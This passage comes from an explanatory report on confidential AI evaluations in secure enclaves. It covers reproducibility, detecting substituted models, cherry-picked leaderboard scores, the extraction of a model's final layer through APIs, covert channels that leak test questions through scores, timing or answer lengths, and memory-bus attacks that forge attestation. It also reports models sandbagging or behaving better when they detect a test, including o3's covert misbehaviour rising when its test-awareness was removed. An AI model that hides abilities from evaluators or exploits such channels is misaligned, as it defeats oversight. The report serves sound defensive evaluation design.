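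Even the 7.5-point gap may come from calculating the two scores differently. A score of 58.9% on 500 questions would mean 294.5 correct answers, so the GPU figure can't be a share of all 500. The paper also mentions 54.6% for the unquantised model, which is exactly 273 out of 500. The 58.9% most likely leaves out unparsable replies, as the enclave's 57.4% does. If so, the like-for-like gap would be 3.2 points with those replies or 1.5 without them, and 500 questions are too few to distinguish either gap from chance.

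The prices also need care. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference, which suggests that both figures describe the enclave. The table gives these ratios:

- enclave to plain CPU: 5.80/2.61 ≈ 2.2
- plain CPU to GPU: 2.61/0.12 ≈ 21.8
- enclave to GPU: 5.80/0.12 ≈ 48

The reported ratio of 21.7 compares a plain CPU with a GPU, and the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference comes from not having a GPU. The enclave itself roughly doubles the price because it needs a larger machine to leave some cores for the host. If the running example's 10,000 questions took 200 tokens each, this small model would take almost 13 days and cost $116 in the enclave, against under three hours and $2.40 on the GPU. An evaluator could afford this, but the hardware is too slow for a large model.

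### Why a repeated test may give a different score

The three CPU set-ups ran the same 4-bit model, and the paper lists a fixed random seed for each task, yet their MMLU scores ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute this spread to random sampling. But models can give different answers even at temperature zero, where they should always pick the most likely token.

The same model can respond differently to the same prompt because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits, but they add up millions of numbers, and the order depends on how they divide the work. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*,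 the order varies mainly because servers process many users' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch changes how the GPU groups the additions. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may change.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the lab used GPU code that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

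How much the hardware and batch size affect a benchmark score depends on the benchmark and the model. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, varying the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. One reasoning model's score on the small AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 points across these configurations. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviations at the usual 16-bit precision were between 0.8 and 1.6 points. The standard deviation for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in the Attestable Audits prototype, was 0.9 points.

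One way to check a score is to run the test again. Readers can't do this when the weights and questions are secret, but a second enclave could. *EigenAI* (2026) explains that a simple comparison settles a dispute only if honest runs always produce identical outputs. Otherwise the checker has to allow a tolerance, and a tolerance of a point or two could hide a real change, such as a quantised model in place of the original.

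Exact repetition slows computation, but estimates of how much vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of the first method at about 61.5% and that of a later version at 34%. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) found that repeatable matrix multiplication could take up to 36 times as long as the standard version. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), however, reports "minimal performance overhead" with code the developer wrote for its own model. These results are compatible, because *LLM-42* also says that efficient versions would take a lot of work specific to each model and chip.

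An evaluator can reproduce a model's outputs more easily than a commercial service can, because the evaluator's enclave has no other users. Thinking Machines Lab found that a server normally gives identical outputs when it receives the same set of requests. The evaluator can therefore fix the question order, batches, software and GPU type, and list them in the settings file. Reproducing the outputs on a different type of GPU is harder. Cooper and colleagues got bit-identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPUs for a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, but their method doesn't cover the other operations.

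The record could also include a hash of all the answers. If two repeatable runs produced the same hash, the reader would know that every answer matched, without seeing any of them.

### Whether customers get the model that took the test

In the Attestable Audits design, the auditor may test a quantised copy while customers use the full model. Schnabl and colleagues treat the copy's score as a valid approximation of the full model's score. The prepare protocol's attestation shows where the copy came from, but not that it behaves like the original.

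Their comparison is too small to settle the question. Counting only valid replies, the 4-bit model scored 56.2% on MMLU and the 8-bit model 57.5%. In the toxicity test, the 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit models gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies out of 500. With so few toxic replies, the test could fail to detect that one version was twice as toxic as another. Quantisation might also make a model fail at a long, difficult task that the original can do, which would be a serious error in a test for dangerous abilities. The researchers suggest that the prepare step could also cover other changes, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far more than quantisation does, so readers would need to know exactly what the enclave did to the weights.

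It would be better to test the version that customers will use. Testing the quantised model is enough if the developer sells that version, but if it sells the full model, the auditor needs an enclave large enough to hold it.

The developer must then show that its service uses this version. Mismatches can happen without dishonesty. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and the model sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Checking the weights alone wouldn't have caught the fault, because it was in the code that ran them.

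Attested serving, as in the inference protocol, gives the strongest evidence because each reply comes with a record of the model that produced it. But it requires the developer to run its whole service in enclaves. Song objects that this restricts the service to particular GPUs, excluding chips such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Song would instead attach a zero-knowledge proof to each reply.

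Outsiders can also look for signs of a different model in the replies. The simplest method is to compare benchmark scores, but it is weak. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that auditors rarely have the budget to repeat a benchmark often enough to detect a quantised substitute.

Karvonen and colleagues compare tokens instead of scores. To choose each token, a model gives every candidate a number, and the software typically adds random noise and takes the highest total. If the checker knows the random seed, it can reproduce the noise and work out which token the right model would have chosen. Honest runs matched on more than 98% of tokens despite rounding. After 300 tokens, the method could separate a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly. Subtle changes were harder to detect. When the two sides used different types of GPU, the method struggled to detect a temperature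 of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in one of the three models.

*API-TAIL* (2026) needs only the text of the replies and no seed. It looks for a provider that sends some requests to a cheaper model, and it measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it:

z = sum of (surprise − expected surprise) / √(sum of variances)

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gives it, and the sums run over all the tokens in the reply. Honest providers use different temperatures and hidden prompts, which shift the z values of all replies together. The test therefore first chooses the temperature that best centres these values on zero. It then counts the replies with z above 3, which a standard normal variable exceeds only about once in 740 draws. The test flags the provider if this count is higher than the advertised model produces under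 a range of legitimate settings.

The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 services that appeared honest. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that used another model for 10% of requests. This took 200 requests and cost less than $0.16 in API charges. Two earlier methods, including the one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), detected no substitution at that rate when calibrated for the same range of legitimate settings.

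In all three settings where *API-TAIL* did worse, the substitute was the previous release of the same model at the same size. In one of them, the test had no chance of detecting the substitute when it handled 10% of requests, and only a 7% chance when it handled 25%. That is a serious weakness, since an older release is an obvious substitute. The researchers tried substitution rates only up to 25%, so it's also unclear how well the test would catch a developer that replaced the model for everyone.

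Both methods require the checker to have the advertised model's weights, which outsiders don't have for a closed model. An enclave could solve this. The developer would load the tested weights into it, the auditor would collect replies through the ordinary API, and the enclave would check the replies against the weights and release only a verdict. But the check would also need any hidden prompts and the reasoning that many models produce before answering but don't show in full. The developer would have to supply these too, and could falsify them.

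### Publishing only the best of many scores

A genuine score can still mislead if the developer chose it from many attempts. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, where the public compares two anonymous answers and votes for the better one. Some developers could test several versions privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

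Publishing only the highest score from several versions of a model overstates its performance, even if all the versions are equally good. The highest of 27 independent scores will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. If each version took its own 500-question test, with a standard error of 2.2 points, the published score would on average be about 4.4 points too high. The effect would be smaller if all the versions answered the same questions, because a lucky choice of questions would then raise all their scores.

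Singh and colleagues demonstrated the role of chance by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the confidence intervals overlap and that any developer may submit private versions. The overlap shows that the difference was noise, but a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from that noise, so the reply doesn't answer the main criticism.

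The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. According to the April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer whose model appears on the leaderboard before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the listed model if the released one differs. Developers may still test several private versions, and when they release one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes should remove the part of the score that was due to luck, but the developer may still have picked the version that best suits Arena's voters.

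A confidential evaluation can control this more strictly, because nobody can take the test without the evaluator's questions. The developer first freezes the model by entering the hashes of its weights, code and settings in a transparency log, much as the LLM Olympiad proposal asks participants to commit to a fixed model. The evaluator then registers the run and gives the enclave the key to the questions only after the entry has appeared. The log might read:

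```
2 March   Developer A freezes version 9f3a...c1
3 March   Run 1 starts on version 9f3a...c1
3 March   Run 1 result: 61.4%
9 March   Developer A freezes version d20e...5b
9 March   Run 2 starts on version d20e...5b
```

Run 2 has no result, perhaps because the machine crashed or because the developer saw a poor score and blocked its publication. Readers couldn't ask which happened if the log left out runs without results. Every entry has to name the developer, because even nearly identical versions of a model have unrelated hashes, so the hashes alone wouldn't show that 27 such versions came from the same developer.

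Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions. But developers may not want competitors to know that an unreleased model exists, or how well it performs. As a compromise, the log could list unreleased versions by number and withhold their scores until the developer publishes any result from the series. An evaluator secretly helping the developer could still run tests outside the log. The log also doesn't cover practice on other tests, so a developer could use its own set of similar questions to choose among its versions.

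### A model that behaves differently when tested

Even if every hash matches, the model may detect that it is being tested. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. A dangerous ability could stay hidden during such a model's evaluation and appear later when a customer uses it. The record would still correctly show that the evaluator and the customer used the same weights. Serving the same inference code doesn't help either, because the customer would get the same hidden behaviour.

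The evaluator can make this harder by writing questions that resemble ordinary requests and removing obvious signs of a test from the prompts. It can also compare the model's test answers with its behaviour in real use. Suppose a model served with attestation refused to help with a cyberattack during the audit but later helps a customer with one. The attestation for that reply proves that the audited model wrote it, so the customer could take the reply to a regulator and the developer couldn't claim that it came from a different version.

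## What the results themselves can reveal

Even a perfect enclave sends out the results that the evaluator and developer have agreed to release. Engineers call everything that leaves the enclave *egress*. The evaluator could learn about the weights from these results, and the developer could learn about the questions from any results it receives. The two sides therefore have to agree what may leave, in what form, and who may receive it.

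### Six kinds of output, from a score to gradients

An evaluator might ask for anything from a single score to the numbers inside the model. In the running example, the 744 billion weights take up 744 gigabytes at one byte each. Suppose the model writes 10,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, and picks each token from a vocabulary of 150,000. The file size and vocabulary are realistic. GLM-5.2, an open model with the same number of weights, has a vocabulary of 154,880 tokens, according to SemiAnalysis, and the cloud provider Lyceum puts its one-byte weight files at 756 gigabytes.

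It takes about 17 bits, slightly more than two bytes, to specify one token out of 150,000. The evaluator might also want the probability that the model gave to every token it could have written, at two bytes per probability. The sizes are then:

- transcripts: 20 million × 2 bytes ≈ 40 megabytes
- full probabilities: 20 million × 150,000 × 2 bytes = 6 terabytes

*Activations* are the numbers a model computes as text passes through its layers. *Gradients* measure how much a result would change if one of the model's weights or inputs changed slightly. To estimate their size, suppose the model has 80 layers and a *width* of 6,000, meaning that each layer represents each token by 6,000 numbers.

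| Output | Size | What the recipient could learn about the model |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 14 bits | Its overall ability |
| A mark for each question | 1.25 kilobytes | Its weak subjects |
| Transcripts | 40 megabytes | Its answers, which could help train another model |
| Full token probabilities | 6 terabytes | Its width and final layer |
| Activations | 240 gigabytes for one layer, 19 terabytes for all | How it represents the text, and possibly some weights |
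| Gradients for all weights | 1.5 terabytes per question | Detailed information about every weight |

The table lists outputs roughly from least to most revealing, which differs from their order by size. For example, probabilities take up more space than one layer's activations but reveal less about how the model works.

### What a limit on size proves

If the developer and evaluator limit the data leaving the enclave to 40 megabytes per run, grading code that hid the weights in the transcripts could take out at most 1/18,600 of them in each run. A message of *n* bits has only 2ⁿ possible forms, so it can't single out one model from more than 2ⁿ possibilities. The developer can rely on this limit without reading the evaluator's grading code, but it has to count every way out of the enclave and every run, because 18,600 runs could carry out the whole model.

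Even with the limit, 40 megabytes could disclose sensitive details. A description of the architecture would fit on a few pages, and the model's width fits in two bytes. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) notes that even the size of the weights and of the code that serves them can be highly sensitive. The host can see roughly how much data goes into the enclave, so a developer that wants to hide the size has to add random data to the file.

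A limit of this size does nothing for the evaluator, whose questions would fit into the transcripts more than six times over.

A large output also doesn't prove that the weights have leaked. The 6 terabytes of probabilities take up eight times as much space as the model, but they are highly repetitive, and this repetition allows an outsider to recover part of the model.

### Recovering a model's final layer

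In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered exact information about the weights of commercial language models using only their APIs. Their method depends on the last step of the computation. The model multiplies the 6,000 numbers representing the text so far by a table of weights, which gives one *logit*, or raw score, for each of the 150,000 tokens. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities.

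Because the table has only 6,000 columns, every list of logits is a mixture of the same 6,000 basic lists. An attacker sends many different prompts and collects the lists. Up to about 6,000, each new list adds something that the attacker couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones. After that, every new list is a combination of lists already collected, and the number at which this happens is the model's width. In symbols:

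Q = W × H

Each column of Q holds the logits for one prompt, W is the final layer, and H holds its inputs. The attacker sees only Q. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, can be applied to Q to find the width and W × G, where G is an unknown square matrix, so the attacker gets the final layer in a scrambled form.

OpenAI's API didn't show complete lists of logits. It gave the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. By adding a large bias B to token *i*, the researchers pushed it into the top five beside a reference token R. If *y* is a logarithm shown by the API and *z* an original logit, then:

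z(R) − z(i) = y(R) − y(i) + B

Each request could boost four tokens at once, so a long series of requests gave the complete list.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layers of two older models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. They found the width of a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for about $200 and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost up to $2,000. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct.

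The attack recovers only the final layer because earlier layers include steps that aren't simple multiplications, and the researchers saw no obvious way to get past those steps. In the running example, the final layer has 900 million weights, or 0.12% of the model. The researchers found no immediate practical use for the recovered layer, though it might help with other attacks.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. A provider can remove the bias option, refuse requests that combine it with probabilities, or add noise to the probabilities. Even when the probabilities were hidden, the researchers could work out the logits by adjusting the biases until the model picked a different token, although this took about 15 times as many requests.

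Evaluators still want probabilities because they allow more precise scores, but a limit on output size wouldn't make the probabilities safe to release. Six thousand complete lists of probabilities take up 1.8 gigabytes, which is a tiny fraction of the size of the weights but about enough for the attack.

For a multiple-choice test, the enclave could instead release probabilities for only the four answer letters, which would total 80 kilobytes for 10,000 questions. The attack needs logits for more tokens than the model's width, so it could never determine a width of 6,000 from lists of the same four tokens.

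### Training another model on the transcripts

Transcripts contain no weights, but someone can use them to train a second model to imitate the first, which is called *distillation*. This can take few examples. In 2025, training on only 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from a Gemini model sharply raised the competition mathematics scores of s1, an open reasoning model. The starting model was already capable, so the examples probably drew out existing abilities more than they taught new ones. Ten thousand transcripts would be enough to pass on a skill of this kind, but far too few to reproduce everything the original model can do.

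How much an evaluation adds to this risk depends on the model. If the model is already on sale, the evaluation adds little, because a competitor can buy 10,000 answers to prompts that suit its purpose. The evaluation adds more if it reveals outputs that customers can't buy, such as those of an unreleased model or a version without safeguards, or the full reasoning when the developer normally shows only a summary.

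Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks like theirs are more dangerous than distillation, which needs only ordinary access. For a commercial developer, distillation looks like the larger threat, since a competitor can use a capable imitation but can do little with a scrambled final layer. The developer can keep the model's reasoning inside the enclave, limit how many transcripts the evaluator receives and forbid the evaluator to train on them. Once the evaluator has copies of the transcripts, only the contract protects the developer.

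### Hiding test questions in a score

The developer's inference code has to read every question. Cutting off the network stops it from sending them out openly, and an allow-list restricts the functions it can call. The code still controls the content, length and timing of the model's answers, and it could use any of these to send a message.

Suppose the developer wants to know whether the test includes a particular question from an old exam. Its hidden code could look for the question and spoil 500 answers if the question appears. The score would then drop from the expected 61% to about 58%. The evaluator would have no reason to find that score suspicious, but the developer would conclude from it that the test includes the question.

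An exact score out of 10,000 can carry at most about 13 bits. Rounding it to a whole percentage leaves 101 possible values, or less than seven bits. This loses little accuracy, because the margin of error with 10,000 questions is already about one percentage point. A drop of three points would still be visible, but copying the questions out through the scores would be impractically slow, since an average question takes up 600 bytes and would need about 700 runs.

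Giving the developer a mark for each question would be much riskier. Those marks can carry up to 1,250 bytes per run, enough for about two complete questions. The actual amount would be lower, because the code can make the model fail a question on purpose but can't always make it succeed.

The enclave can limit these messages further by releasing results only in a fixed format, such as this one:

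```
status: completed
score_percent: 61
```

An error message should be a code from a short list, because free text could quote a question. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* similarly proposes an evaluation environment that discloses information only in a format both sides have agreed on in advance.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes ideal hardware as guaranteeing each side that the other will learn only the final result. Even then, the developer could use the result to answer a few yes-or-no questions about the test. PySyft lets the parties choose who receives a result, so the evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping the score to itself at first. The developer could still get its answers once the evaluator published the score.

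### Timing, length and repeated runs

The host can see when an enclave finishes its work. If a run could end at any second within an hour, the finishing time alone can carry almost 12 bits. If the enclave sends out each answer as soon as it is ready, hidden code can also leak one bit per answer by making it fast or slow, which adds up to another 1,250 bytes over 10,000 answers. The remedy is to hold all the results until an agreed time, later than the longest permitted run. This doesn't hide changes in the machine's power use, which the host can also watch.

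Encryption conceals the text of an answer but not its length. If each answer can have any length from 1 to 2,000 tokens, its length can carry about 11 bits, and 10,000 lengths can carry nearly 14 kilobytes. The lengths could therefore leak about 23 complete questions, even if only the evaluator could decrypt the answers. The enclave can prevent this by padding every answer to 2,000 tokens and sending all the answers in one block. The block would always be 40 megabytes, which is small enough to send easily.

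These channels would matter in an arrangement like AVERI's evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google supplied the hidden inference code and owned the cloud, so it could have both sent and received such a message. Nothing suggests that it did. Trask and colleagues don't say whether they padded the responses or delayed their release.

Every run should also start in a new enclave. Otherwise, the code could save the questions and leak a few more of them each time. A developer could still leak them by submitting slightly different code for each run, with the first version leaking the first question, the next version the second, and so on. The evaluator therefore needs to limit the number of versions, as NIST does for face-recognition software, and can also use a different selection of questions each time.

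### The case for access to internals

Restricting outgoing data protects both sides, but some evaluators argue that they already see too little. They mainly worry that a model may behave differently when tested. Future of Life Institute (2026) quotes METR's warning that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance. The institute concludes that METR couldn't have detected sandbagging without access to the model's internal reasoning.

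Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with AVERI, presents evidence that o3 behaved better when it thought it was being tested. In a joint experiment with OpenAI, researchers edited the model's written reasoning. When they removed passages in which it considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

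A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for this in its model Mythos Preview, partly with *probes*, small programs trained to detect a concept in a model's activations. The model mentioned being in a test in 0.8% of cases, but its activations indicated awareness in 6.5%. In another analysis, Anthropic translated activations into ordinary language and found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time.

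These results support different kinds of access. The o3 experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning, but its output was text, so an enclave could allow such edits without releasing anything more revealing than a transcript. Detecting unstated awareness of a test requires access to the model's activations. It also requires more interpretation, because a probe may respond to something that only resembles such awareness, and a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour.

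Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have a model's full written reasoning, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and permission to train it further. It also wants them to have equivalents of any methods the developer's own staff use, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need them. Apollo and AVERI test models themselves and would benefit from this policy, but the argument for it doesn't depend on their interests. If a developer relies on activations to show that its model is safe, an outsider who sees only text can't check that evidence.

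In their paper on expanding access, Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to the stakes. A minor update might need only ordinary queries, while a large jump in ability might call for limited internal data, such as probabilities. They would reserve full access to activations and gradients for cases such as when a release decision depends on the result or when technology can protect the developer's secrets. This seems sensible, although a developer may not know in advance that an apparently minor update has introduced a serious problem.

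### The Pour Demain architecture

The Brussels think tank Pour Demain has tried to design a system that gives evaluators this access without giving them the weights. Its work began with *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, in which Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued that outsiders need to look inside general-purpose models to find hidden risks. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes the resulting architecture. It consists of an enclave, an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" through which evaluators request measurements, and a controlled route for releasing results.

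McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work on the enclave software Tinfoil, list four kinds of access in the design:

- **Activation capture** records the numbers inside the model, so that an evaluator can use probes to look for signs such as awareness of a test.
- **Representation steering** changes those numbers during a run. An evaluator could suppress the model's sense of being in a test and see whether its answers change.
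- **Expert-routing analysis** applies to models that use only some of their weights for each token. GLM-5.2, for instance, uses 40 billion of its 744 billion. The analysis shows which groups of weights, called experts, handle which text.
- **Input gradients** show which parts of a prompt affect the answer most. They can also help an evaluator find prompts that defeat the model's safeguards.

The interface is supposed to provide these signals without exposing the weights, but some could reveal the weights indirectly. For example, if a tiny model computes 3a + 5b, its gradients with respect to the inputs a and b are 3 and 5, which are its weights. Research cited by Carlini and colleagues showed in 2019 that gradients are enough to copy a simple two-layer network almost exactly. Nobody had extended such attacks to large language models when Carlini and colleagues wrote, but the result is a good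 reason to treat gradients with caution.

Raw activations can also reveal weights. If a layer multiplies 6,000 numbers by a square table of weights, an evaluator who saw the numbers before and after this step could solve for the table using about 6,000 examples, or 144 megabytes of activations. A size limit far below 744 gigabytes could still let those activations through.

The controlled route out of the enclave, where the design restricts and monitors what evaluators export, is therefore as important as the interface. One effective restriction would be to run the analysis inside the enclave and release only its conclusions. In the running example, one layer's activations take up 240 gigabytes, but a probe that rates each answer in two bytes produces only 20 kilobytes. The evaluator would learn which answers showed signs of awareness without receiving the activations.

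Approving the types of output in advance works well when the evaluator knows what it is looking for. Researchers who study a model's internals often look at the data, form a hypothesis and test it, and each step may require a new type of output. Someone then has to decide whether each request is safe, and over a long investigation, many small outputs can together reveal more about the weights than any one of them does. The two sides could agree at the start on a limit for the total amount of output and let the evaluator decide how to use it.

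The paper describes three ways to deploy the system. Each distributes trust differently among the parties, so a developer that rejects one might accept another. The paper presents the underlying enclave technology as ready for production and the instrumentation layer as a design that still has to be built and tested. It proposes a pilot facility with a limited scope.

Pour Demain has already tested some of the parts. In work reported in June 2026, it ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, on eight GPUs with confidential mode on. It used *vLLM-Lens*, an existing tool from the UK AI Security Institute for probing and steering large models, which slowed the model considerably. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain also demonstrated its access controls. The test showed that researchers can study a very large model's activations inside an enclave. Because GLM-5.1's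 weights are public, the test provides little evidence about whether the controls would stop a skilled evaluator from reconstructing secret weights.

Alejandro Tlaie, who led this research, moved to OpenMined in September 2026. In Brussels on 16 November, the two organisations presented a proposal for a European pilot, according to OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026).

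### Transcripts or only totals

Releasing only total scores is safest for the developer, but an evaluator has strong reasons to read the model's answers. A low score may mean the model lacked the ability, refused to help, or gave correct answers in a format that the grading code couldn't read. Transcripts help an evaluator tell these cases apart. They may also show that the model cheated, or reveal a danger that nobody had thought to measure.

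The 2026 Gemini evaluation shows how the two preferences can be reconciled. The general design by Trask and colleagues sends only aggregate metrics to the evaluator, but in this evaluation AVERI's staff read the full responses. Google gave up little by allowing this, because any customer could already get answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A developer might well refuse to share transcripts from an unreleased model without safeguards, because they could contain working instructions for an attack and material for distillation.

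One compromise is to release a random sample of the transcripts. If the evaluator reads 200 out of 10,000, it has a 98% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects 2% of answers, but only an 18% chance if the fault affects 0.1%. A sample is therefore good for checking the grading code but poor for finding rare behaviour. The enclave must choose the sample at random after the model has finished, so that the developer can't write code that gives clean answers only in the transcripts to be inspected.

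A language model acting as go-between inside the enclave, as *Auditor in a box* proposes, could read the other 9,800. It could count refusals and unreadable answers and flag suspicious transcripts. The developer and evaluator could agree in advance that the evaluator may read up to 50 flagged transcripts in full, perhaps on a screen at the developer's premises if they contain dangerous instructions. The evaluator would still miss problems the model failed to flag, so the evaluator should also check some unflagged transcripts to estimate how often that happens.

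## Attacks on the enclave hardware and the question of who hosts it

In the autumn of 2025, two research teams showed that someone who can open a server can defeat the memory encryption of Intel's and AMD's processors with parts costing less than $1,000. This encryption is meant to keep a server's owner from reading the weights or questions inside an enclave, but the owner can always open the server. The confidentiality of an evaluation therefore depends heavily on who hosts it.

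### Why encrypted memory still shows patterns

A processor exchanges data with the memory chips over wires called the *memory bus*. Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt this data *deterministically*, meaning that the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted block. Someone who watches the bus can't read an encrypted block but can recognise when the same one appears again at that address.

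Suppose a program keeps writing the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address, and the watcher sees this:

```
time   address   encrypted block
1      0x40      7c e1 09 ...
2      0x40      19 b4 d2 ...
3      0x40      7c e1 09 ...
```

The first and third answers must be the same, and the second must be different. A watcher who learns that the first answer was "yes" also knows the other two. Intel (2025) describes the result of such watching as a dictionary that translates encrypted blocks back into data. The dictionary works best for data with few possible values. A cryptographic key has an enormous number of possible values, but software often handles a key in small pieces that each have only a few. A watcher may therefore recover the key piece by piece without breaking the encryption.

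The weights probably leak less this way, because each part of them stays at its own address and produces few repeated blocks. The test questions could be more exposed if the program writes them one after another to the same address. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites research on stealing a neural network's inputs from an enclave by watching for repeated blocks.

Encryption can hide repetition by mixing in a value that changes with every message. Nvidia does this on the link between the CPU and the GPU, where Nertney and Mandakolathur call identical encrypted messages "unacceptable". Intel's enclaves for personal computers also had stronger memory encryption, but it covered only 512 megabytes. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel moved to deterministic encryption to raise the limit to a terabyte.

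### Three attacks from 2025

All three attacks use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. In WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used one to watch the memory bus of a server with Intel's older SGX enclaves. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, they extracted the key that signs attestation reports, using second-hand electronics that cost less than $1,000.

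They then tried the key on systems that rely on SGX. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer whose company builds on enclaves, says that they joined a blockchain project's test network with a forged report. The network sent them a secret meant only for genuine enclaves.

Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Its interposer manipulates the signals on the bus, which gives an attacker access to memory that the processor should protect. KU Leuven puts the cost at less than 50 euros and says the attack leaves no trace. It also says data-centre maintenance staff could have the necessary access.

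TEE.fail extended the WireTap approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and so to the confidential virtual machines that AI evaluations use. Previous work had put the cost of watching a memory bus at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it for less than $1,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, points out that the attacker also needs control of the operating system, but the owner of a machine already has that. The attack takes three minutes according to Schneier and about 15 according to the forum post.

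On AMD's newest processors, the team extracted signing keys from a cryptographic library running inside a confidential virtual machine. These processors have a feature that hides the encrypted memory from the host's software, but not from someone reading the memory bus.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
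| Enclaves | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Access | Physical | Brief access to the motherboard | Physical, plus control of the operating system |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| What the attacker gets | SGX attestation key | Access to protected memory | Intel's certified key for the machine; signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine |

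### How a stolen CPU key undermines the GPU's report

Every TDX attestation report depends on a key that Intel certifies for the machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a fully updated machine, which let them sign any report they liked on any computer. According to the forum post, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed Intel's standard check at the highest trust level. A developer who compared the measurements with the expected ones would have caught this forgery, but a forger can just as easily copy the expected ones.

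The attack doesn't reveal the secret key inside an Nvidia GPU. But a GPU's report shows only that a genuine GPU in confidential mode answered the request, not which computer it is in. Software in the confidential virtual machine normally links the GPU to the computer, but the developer trusts this software only because of the CPU's report, so a forged CPU report makes the link worthless. Chuang and colleagues passed attestation by presenting a GPU report from a different computer as their own, while running their programs without any protection.

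In the running example, the developer would see a valid signature, the right nonce, the expected measurements and a genuine GPU, so every check would succeed. The developer would then encrypt the 1.5 terabytes of weights with the public key in the forged report. An ordinary program would hold the matching private key, so the host would have a readable copy of the model.

An attacker can use a key extracted months earlier from another server instead of tampering with the machine that receives the weights, provided that the developer accepts any genuine Intel chip. Guards at a data centre can't prevent this, because the attacker can extract the key in private and then pretend to be in the data centre.

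### What the chipmakers promise

Intel says these attacks fall outside the protection its memory encryption offers, a limit it stated in a 2021 paper. It has therefore not entered WireTap or Battering RAM in the public register of vulnerabilities. Intel takes the same position on the later attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update, so servers that use them will stay vulnerable for as long as they run.

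Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors have a mode that checks memory integrity, which partly protects against Battering RAM's use of an interposer to redirect data. The mode doesn't stop someone from watching the memory bus, and Intel lists both generations among those affected by TEE.fail.

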